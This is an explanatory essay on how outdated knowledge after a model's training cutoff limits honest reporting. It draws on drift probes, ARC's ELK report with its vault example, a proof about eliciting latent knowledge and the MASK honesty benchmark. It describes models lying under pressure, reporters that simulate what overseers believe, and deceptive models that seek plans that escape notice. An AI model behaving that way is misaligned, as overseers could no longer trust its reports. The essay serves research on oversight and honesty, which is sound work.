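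The researchers conclude that the probe detects what the model knows rather than some feature of the question. The results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. The two probes had therefore learned to classify the same kind of question differently. Some of the questions had probably also appeared in the probes' training data, because the largest comparison used 985 questions and the fifth of the data set aside for testing contains only about 700.

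A stricter test would be to train a probe on Llama 2's activations with labels based on Mistral's cutoff. If that probe worked just as well, the signal would come mainly from the question.

### How a model could show signs of a later change

It is puzzling that a model could carry any sign of an event after its training. If two coaches had identical records at the cutoff and one unexpectedly lost the job a year later, nothing in the weights could reveal which one. Unless later information reached the model in fine-tuning, the probe must rely on something in the training data that made a change more likely.

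**Frequent turnover.** Some posts change hands more often than others. If holders leave at a constant rate and stay for T years on average, the chance that a post has changed hands t years after the cutoff is

P(changed) = 1 − e^(−t/T).

If coaches stay for an average of two years and company owners for 20, the chance of a change after three and a half years is 83 percent for the coach and 16 percent for the owner. A probe that recognized only whether a fact was about a coach or an owner would therefore rank many pairs correctly.

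Models seem to represent whether a kind of fact can change. Fierro and colleagues found that probes could tell changeable from fixed kinds of fact with 74 to 89 percent accuracy, even for kinds the probes had not been trained on. The popularity of the facts' subjects did not explain the result.

Turnover alone can't explain the difference between the models on the test with identical questions, because both were asked about the same post. But more time had passed since the earlier cutoff, so turnover combined with elapsed time could explain part of it.

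A model may also have learned that someone was likely to leave their post soon. In September 2022, Tom Wolf was near the end of his second term as governor, and Pennsylvania doesn't allow a third in a row. Llama 2's training data could have contained this and the names of the candidates to succeed him.

The test with identical questions doesn't rule out this explanation and may even favor it. When someone new took over a post between the two models' cutoffs, the older model had learned about a person late in their tenure, while the newer model had learned about a successor who had just started.

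The probe might react to subjects the model knows little about, such as small clubs that change coaches often. The controls count most strongly against this explanation, because both models answered about the same subjects and measures of uncertainty did poorly. One model may still have known more about a subject than the other.

Elbadry and colleagues propose that the signal reflects competition between names. They artificially strengthened a closely related signal, the average difference in activations between outdated and correct answers about heads of government. This made the model's outdated answer less likely, while the score for the current officeholder's name rose at least slightly in all five models tested. Similar shifts occurred for some correct and invented answers, so they concluded that the signal doesn't specifically represent whether an answer is outdated. Competition between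 names fits the explanation based on long tenures, because a deputy or leading candidate may already compete with the officeholder's name in the training data.

Sudden deaths and resignations would provide a better test. Researchers could match each case with someone in a similar post who had served equally long and stayed. If the probe could still tell the two groups apart, later information would probably have leaked into the model. If it could not, the probe would be estimating the risk of a change rather than detecting one.

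### Deciding when to search

An estimate of that risk would still help in deciding when to search. Elbadry and colleagues say that searching only when the probe indicates a change gives comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but they give no figures for this.

Suppose a system searches only when a probe flags an answer as outdated. If 100 of 1,000 answers are outdated, and the probe catches 85 percent of them while wrongly flagging 15 percent of the others, the system would search for 85 outdated answers and 135 current ones. That is 220 searches instead of 1,000, with 15 outdated answers missed. These rates are consistent with an AUROC of about 0.93.

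The models themselves appear to make little use of the signal. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and 8 to 9 percent of answers from Mistral and Llama 3.1. Software outside the model would therefore have to read it from the activations, which users of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra can't access. A model's activations may also contain information that its answers leave out, and whether that information counts as latent knowledge affects how much an overseer can learn from the model's reports.

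The largest of the six models has only 9 billion parameters, and none has a cutoff after June 2024. Facts had little time to change after the newest models' cutoffs. Qwen 2.5 gave only 37 recognizably outdated answers in the data set, so its result is especially uncertain. The researchers also tested only four unusually clear-cut kinds of fact, so the same probe may not detect outdated medical guidance.

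### Predicting how long a fact stays true

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, describe an earlier method that needs no access to a model's activations. They trained small language models to estimate from a fact's wording how long it would stay true, using the dates of past changes in Wikidata and phrases about duration in news articles. Their systems came within three years of the right duration for 65 percent of changeable facts from real search queries, compared with 11 percent for always guessing the average.

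The estimate then determines how much to trust an old answer. If d is the predicted duration and m is the time between the model's training and the question, the system should lower its confidence when

m > d.

The researchers applied this idea to two question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018 and tested on answers from 2021. By then, 48 percent of the answers had changed. One system's accuracy fell from 36.0 to 17.4 percent, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. Accepting only answers above a certain confidence level would have given 55 percent accuracy in 2018 but 27 percent at the same level in 2021.

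Adjusting for predicted duration reduced the calibration error by 50 to 60 percent. Setting confidence to zero for exactly the answers that had changed would have reduced it by 54 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other. By this measure, knowing how long such facts usually last helped almost as much as knowing which ones had changed. But calibration error can fall when average confidence moves closer to the system's actual accuracy, even if the system still can't tell which answers are wrong.

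Predicting changes from a duration estimate and the model's cutoff would also be a useful comparison for the drift probe. Elbadry and colleagues tested the probe only against methods based on uncertainty and correctness and against another probe trained on the same labels. If the duration estimate and cutoff predicted changes just as well, reading the activations would add little.

Zhang and Choi simplified the problem by ignoring when a fact became true. Their rule treats a governor in the eighth year of office like one who has just been sworn in. Including the start date would fix this, but it would not help with changes that break a long pattern, such as the end of the *Chevron* rule or the new findings on beta-blockers. A system that relied on past durations would probably have rated the old rule and the old advice as long-lasting and given them low priority for checking.

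## What an honest report about consequences can and cannot establish

An overseer who can't check every assumption behind a plan can ask the model what the plan will cause, but the answer helps only if the model reports what it believes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, often shortened to ELK, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Latent knowledge is something a model represents internally that its overseers cannot observe and that it may not report. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

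A solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would produce honest reports, but it would not bring a model's knowledge up to date. A model could report exactly what it expects from a plan and still be wrong if the plan's safety depends on something that changed after the model was trained.

### A vault, a diamond and a camera

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI operates the building's equipment, often in sequences too complicated for people to follow. It chooses its actions in three steps:

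1. A prediction model takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterward.
2. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict their judgments.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best-rated prediction.

Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. But the model could hardly predict that video correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so the overseers would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

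To get an answer, they could add a "reporter", a part that uses the model's internal results to answer questions, and train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened. But two very different reporters would answer all these training questions correctly. A "direct translator" expresses the model's internal results in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when a plan fools people, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

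The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later proved that one broad class of methods can't guarantee an honest model. Suppose the people or software that judge a model's answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A model that has learned to predict the judges' verdicts then does as well in training as an honest one. If the training method has no other way to prefer the honest model, it may produce either. For example, a model trained on an engineer's correct labels might learn to recognize faulty code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two models'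 answers would differ only on faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

Predictable mistakes during training are worse, because every fully capable model learns to copy them. A judge who still believes the old advice on beta-blockers would make this kind of mistake by marking the new advice as wrong.

### Harms that the model does not know about

ELK covers only what a model knows. Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a failure if the resulting model understands a question but gives an unambiguously wrong answer that it knows is wrong. Their formal goal is a model that never gives an answer it clearly "knows" to be worse than another. A model that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance meets this goal.

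"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that even an honest reporter can answer wrongly. In one proposal for training the reporter, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels what really happened. Sometimes the trick may fool the prediction model too. The direct translator, which is the honest reporter, then also answers wrongly, because it can only translate what the model has worked out.

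Suppose the vault door stays locked in a power failure when the vault AI's training data ends. A contractor later installs a lock that opens in a power failure, so that people can't be trapped in a fire. Nobody tells the AI. When a thief gets in, the AI plans to cut the power to hold the thief inside. An overseer asks whether the diamond will still be in the building afterward. The reporter, a perfect direct translator, answers yes. The overseer approves the plan, the door opens and the thief leaves with the diamond.

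The elicitation did not fail by ARC's standard, because the model had no knowledge of the new lock for the reporter to reveal.

The case is harder when a model's internal activity contains some sign that a fact has changed. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they list features that together would strongly suggest it, including that part of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that the model performs better because of it. The signal that Elbadry and colleagues' drift probe detected is a weak candidate for knowledge, since removing it changed few of the models' answers and it may reflect only how likely a change was. If it does, a perfect reporter could report at most that the lock was the kind of thing people replace.

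### When an honest answer is also true

Friedl and colleagues define honesty and truthfulness exactly. They describe the world as a set of variables, with arrows showing which ones influence which. The AI system that answers questions, called the agent, has its own version of this diagram, which may be wrong. It also observes some variables directly.

Let Y be the variable that a question asks about, o what the agent observes, and P_A the probabilities in the agent's own picture of the world. Then the answer y is truthful if

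Y = y,

and it is honest if, for every other possible answer y′,

P_A(Y = y, given o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′, given o).

An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it is the agent's best guess. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two soccer referees who rely on assistants to judge whether a player is offside. The first has assistants who are right 99 percent of the time and follows them on an occasion when they are wrong. The second has perfect assistants but believes they took bribes, and so overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest but make the wrong decision. The first could not have done better with the information available, while the second had all the necessary information and misjudged it.

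Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which such mistakes disappear. If an agent is in a position to guess Y correctly, then above some level of capability its best guess is always right, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Being in a position to guess correctly is a strict requirement, because for anything the agent might observe, there must be one most likely answer, and that answer must be correct with probability 1. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the observations leaving only one possible answer.

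The proof builds on an earlier result that a highly capable agent must have a nearly accurate picture of its world. Write δ for the amount by which the agent falls short of the best achievable score. For some constant K,

P_A(the true answer, given o) ≥ 1 − Kδ.

Once δ is small enough that Kδ is less than one half, the agent considers the true answer more likely than all the others combined.

Friedl and colleagues do not apply the theorem to knowledge cutoffs, but an inference about them follows directly. Suppose a fact may have changed since the cutoff, and the agent's observations would be identical either way. If q is the probability of such a change, then even in an accurate picture of the world

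P(old answer, given o) = 1 − q and P(some new answer, given o) = q.

Unless q is 0 or 1, more than one answer remains possible, and the theorem's condition fails. A more capable model wouldn't do better, because the missing information is in neither its weights nor its context. In the vault example, a perfect reasoner who hadn't heard about the new lock would also have expected the door to stay shut.

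Honest answers can still be useful, even though the theorem no longer guarantees that they are true. If q is 2 percent, a capable agent that keeps giving the old answer is right 98 percent of the time.

The definition of capability also assumes information that a deployed model may not have. In the formal setting, a fully capable agent chooses the best way to answer for every change in its environment. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather agent whose wind gauge jams and shows no wind. A fully capable agent stops trusting the gauge and estimates the wind from its other measurements, but in the example the agent has learned that the gauge is stuck. The vault AI was told nothing about the lock, so it had no reason to change how it answered.

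Two other assumptions are hard to satisfy after a cutoff. First, the agent's world model must contain the same variables as the world. A new law may require a permit that did not exist when the training data ended, and an agent with no concept of this permit can't assign a probability to lacking it. Second, the agent's answer must affect nothing beyond its own score, which isn't the case when an overseer uses the answer to decide whether a plan goes ahead. Other researchers have partly extended the earlier result behind the theorem to such cases.

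### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Tests of whether models tell the truth often mix up honesty and knowledge, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. For instance, the model may have to write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass.

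The test extracts three things from each example: the statement S that the model makes under pressure, its belief B, and the correct answer T. To find B, the researchers ask about the same claim three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. Then

the model lies if S ≠ B, and it is inaccurate if B ≠ T.

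The two measures can give different results. Suppose, for example, that Josh Shapiro is governor of Pennsylvania and someone asks a model who the governor is.

| What the model believes | What it says under pressure | Honest? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | Shapiro | Yes | Yes |
| Shapiro | Wolf | No | No |
| Wolf | Wolf | Yes | No |
| Wolf | Shapiro | No | Yes |

The third row shows a model sincerely reporting an outdated belief. The report easily passes the consistency check because the model's answers don't vary. An overseer can't tell from a high honesty score alone how often this happens.

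Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, none of which was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27 percent and Grok 2 in 63 percent. These models are old now, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. The trend across models is more informative, because it shows that models did not become more honest as they became more knowledgeable. Among 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

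Two features of the test limit what it can show about outdated knowledge. The test does not count evasion under pressure as lying, so a high honesty score may partly reflect evasion. The researchers also tried to set their prompts in years covered by the training data, because a model given a later year may reasonably conclude that the facts have changed. This helps isolate lying but leaves out most changes after the cutoff.

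### From a sincere report to a harmful plan

The definitions make it possible to state exactly how an honest model can approve a harmful plan:

1. An honest report states what the model considers most probable.
2. Some of the beliefs behind it date from training.
3. The plan is safe only if a particular fact still holds, and that fact has changed.
4. Nothing in the model's context shows the change.
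5. The model can therefore sincerely report that it expects no harm, and the plan can still do harm.

The conclusion is only that such cases are possible. How common they are depends on how often steps 3 and 4 hold. There are also reasonable objections to several parts of the argument.

**Reporting probabilities.** A model doesn't have to give only its best guess. As Friedl and colleagues note, one can also read a question about an uncertain variable as a request for probabilities, and researchers have long known how to reward honest ones. One method penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the reported probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes that the probability is b, the expected penalty is

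b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²,

which is smallest when p = b. The forecaster does best by reporting exactly what it believes.

Such a report would be an improvement on "no harm expected". If the vault AI put the chance of losing the diamond at 3 percent and the overseer approved the plan anyway, the loss would be an accepted risk instead of an unforeseen harm. But the reported risk, b, comes from the same world model as the AI's other predictions. If vault locks are never replaced in that model, the AI will honestly report a risk close to zero. And if b reflects only the general chance that something has changed, it will be about the same for every similar plan, so the overseer can't use it to decide which one to stop.

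The same applies when a model admits that its knowledge ends on a certain date. The admission is honest and usually worth making, but it gives an overseer equal reason to doubt the plan's details about the lock, the camera, the alarm and the building's address. An overseer who sees the same warning on every plan will probably stop reading it.

**Forecasting change.** A model can also reason about what has probably changed since its training. This works well for changes with a schedule, such as the end of a governor's last permitted term or a law with a published start date. For other changes it may not alter the honest answer for a long time. If a fact changes at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that it has changed reaches one half after

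(ln 2) / λ years.

If a fact has a 5 percent chance of changing each year, almost 14 years pass before it is more likely than not to have changed. Until then, a model that answers with its best guess will honestly report that it hasn't changed.

Soccer coaches change much more often. If they stay for two years on average, λ is 0.5, and after about 17 months a given coach has more likely than not left. An honest model should then answer "no" when someone asks whether the old coach is still there. But if someone asks who the coach is, the old name may still be the honest answer, because it might have a probability of 40 percent while no single successor has more than 10 percent. Asking a model about its plan's assumptions can therefore reveal doubt that asking about the plan itself would not.

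**Searching.** If the vault AI reads the maintenance log before it acts, step 4 no longer holds, and an honest report will probably mention the lock. Search is the most direct answer to the argument, and it works when the model checks the right source, finds current information and relies on it. Otherwise, the argument applies again. An old building manual could even lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, as outdated documents did in Ahmed and colleagues' tests.

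Better models should overcome some of these failures. A model that dismisses the current log in its context as fake is like the referee who suspects a bribe. It has the information, so more capability should help. Models can also get better at deciding when to search and judging which document applies. But if the only available document is an old manual, the model is like the referee with a mistaken assistant, and even a perfect reasoner could make the same error.

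As models improve, how much of the problem remains will depend on how many important changes leave no record that a model can access. News about heads of state is easy to find, but a replaced lock, a changed setting on a company's server or a private agreement between two firms may not appear in any document the model can open.

The main purpose of ELK is to reveal what a model knows but doesn't report. A model that doesn't know about the new lock can't be using it to help the thief. Honest reports would therefore still expose a model that planned to do harm, even if they missed unplanned harm. This remains a strong reason to work on honesty, because a deceptive model can search for the plan most likely to escape notice, while a model with an outdated belief causes harm only when the change happens to matter.

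However, someone else may intend the harm. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI could help protect people from others who try to manipulate them, but they concede that an AI completely oblivious to an adversary can't defend anyone against it. A thief who knows about the new lock could break in precisely because the AI will respond by cutting the power. Likewise, an attacker could exploit the published flaw in the clinic's copy of the requests library, which the agent had sincerely reported as free of known problems.

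A second problem is that overseers can't easily confirm that a harmful mistake was sincere. Both an honest model with a stale belief and a dishonest model would say "I expected no harm." The human simulator would also give that answer whenever the overseer expected no harm. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos 5 is a warning, since the company later regretted making strong claims about what its models had believed based only on their writing.

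Overseers can partly test whether a mistake was sincere by adding the missing fact to the context and asking again. If the vault AI is told about the lock and still predicts that cutting the power will hold the thief, ignorance was not the only problem. If it changes its answer, the original mistake may have been sincere. But a human simulator would also change its answer, because the overseer now knows about the lock and no longer expects the plan to work.

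### An illustration with 20 facts

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how a small risk per fact can add up. Suppose a plan rests on n facts that change independently, each at a yearly rate λ, and that the model's knowledge is a years old. The chance that any one fact still holds is e^(−λa), so the chance that at least one has changed is

1 − e^(−nλa).

With 20 facts that each change at a rate of 5 percent a year, and knowledge that is 18 months old, nλa is 20 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.5. Each fact has a 93 percent chance of still being true, but there is a 78 percent chance that at least one has changed.

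Most changes are harmless. If one change in 50 makes the plan harmful, the chance of harm is

1 − e^(−nλa/50) = 1 − e^(−0.03), or about 3 percent.

About 30 plans in 1,000 would then do harm, even though the model sincerely reported each time that it expected none. If the model or its overseer checks 15 of the 20 facts and corrects any that have changed, only the other five can still cause harm, and the number of harmful plans falls to about 7 in 1,000. The table also shows results for a model whose knowledge is four months old, which is about how old the knowledge of several recent models was at release.

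| Facts left unchecked | Age of knowledge | Chance that at least one has changed | Harmful plans per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 months | 78% | 30 |
| 5 | 18 months | 31% | 7 |
| 20 | 4 months | 28% | 7 |
| 5 | 4 months | 8% | 2 |

In this example, checking three-quarters of the facts helps about as much as using a model with much newer knowledge. The newer model's advantage shrinks as it ages, but an overseer can repeat the checks for every plan.

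The figure of 7 assumes that every check finds the current answer. A check can miss a change because the search returns an old page or the model rejects a new one. If checks miss one change in five, the 15 checked facts carry as much risk as three unchecked ones, and the number of harmful plans rises to about 12.

The number of harmful plans that remain also depends on which facts the overseer checks. Suppose the average rate of change stays at 5 percent a year, but 15 of the facts change at 6 percent and the other five at 2 percent. Checking the 15 faster-changing facts leaves about 3 harmful plans in 1,000. If instead 15 facts change at 2 percent and five at 14 percent, checking the 15 slower-changing facts leaves about 21 in 1,000.

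An overseer may also learn the wrong lesson from experience. With no checks, about 750 of the 1,000 plans rely on at least one outdated fact and still do no harm. An overseer who reviews the plans afterward will find many outdated assumptions and few bad results, and may conclude that such assumptions can be ignored.

The calculation treats each plan as a separate case, but copies of one model share the same weights and stale beliefs. If 1,000 buildings use the same vault AI and the same supplier replaces all their locks, none of the plans to cut the power will work. Failures could still average 30 in 1,000 over many years, even if hundreds of plans failed in the same week and almost none failed before it. A long record of accurate reports would have given the overseers little warning, because the reports were accurate only while the old locks were in place.
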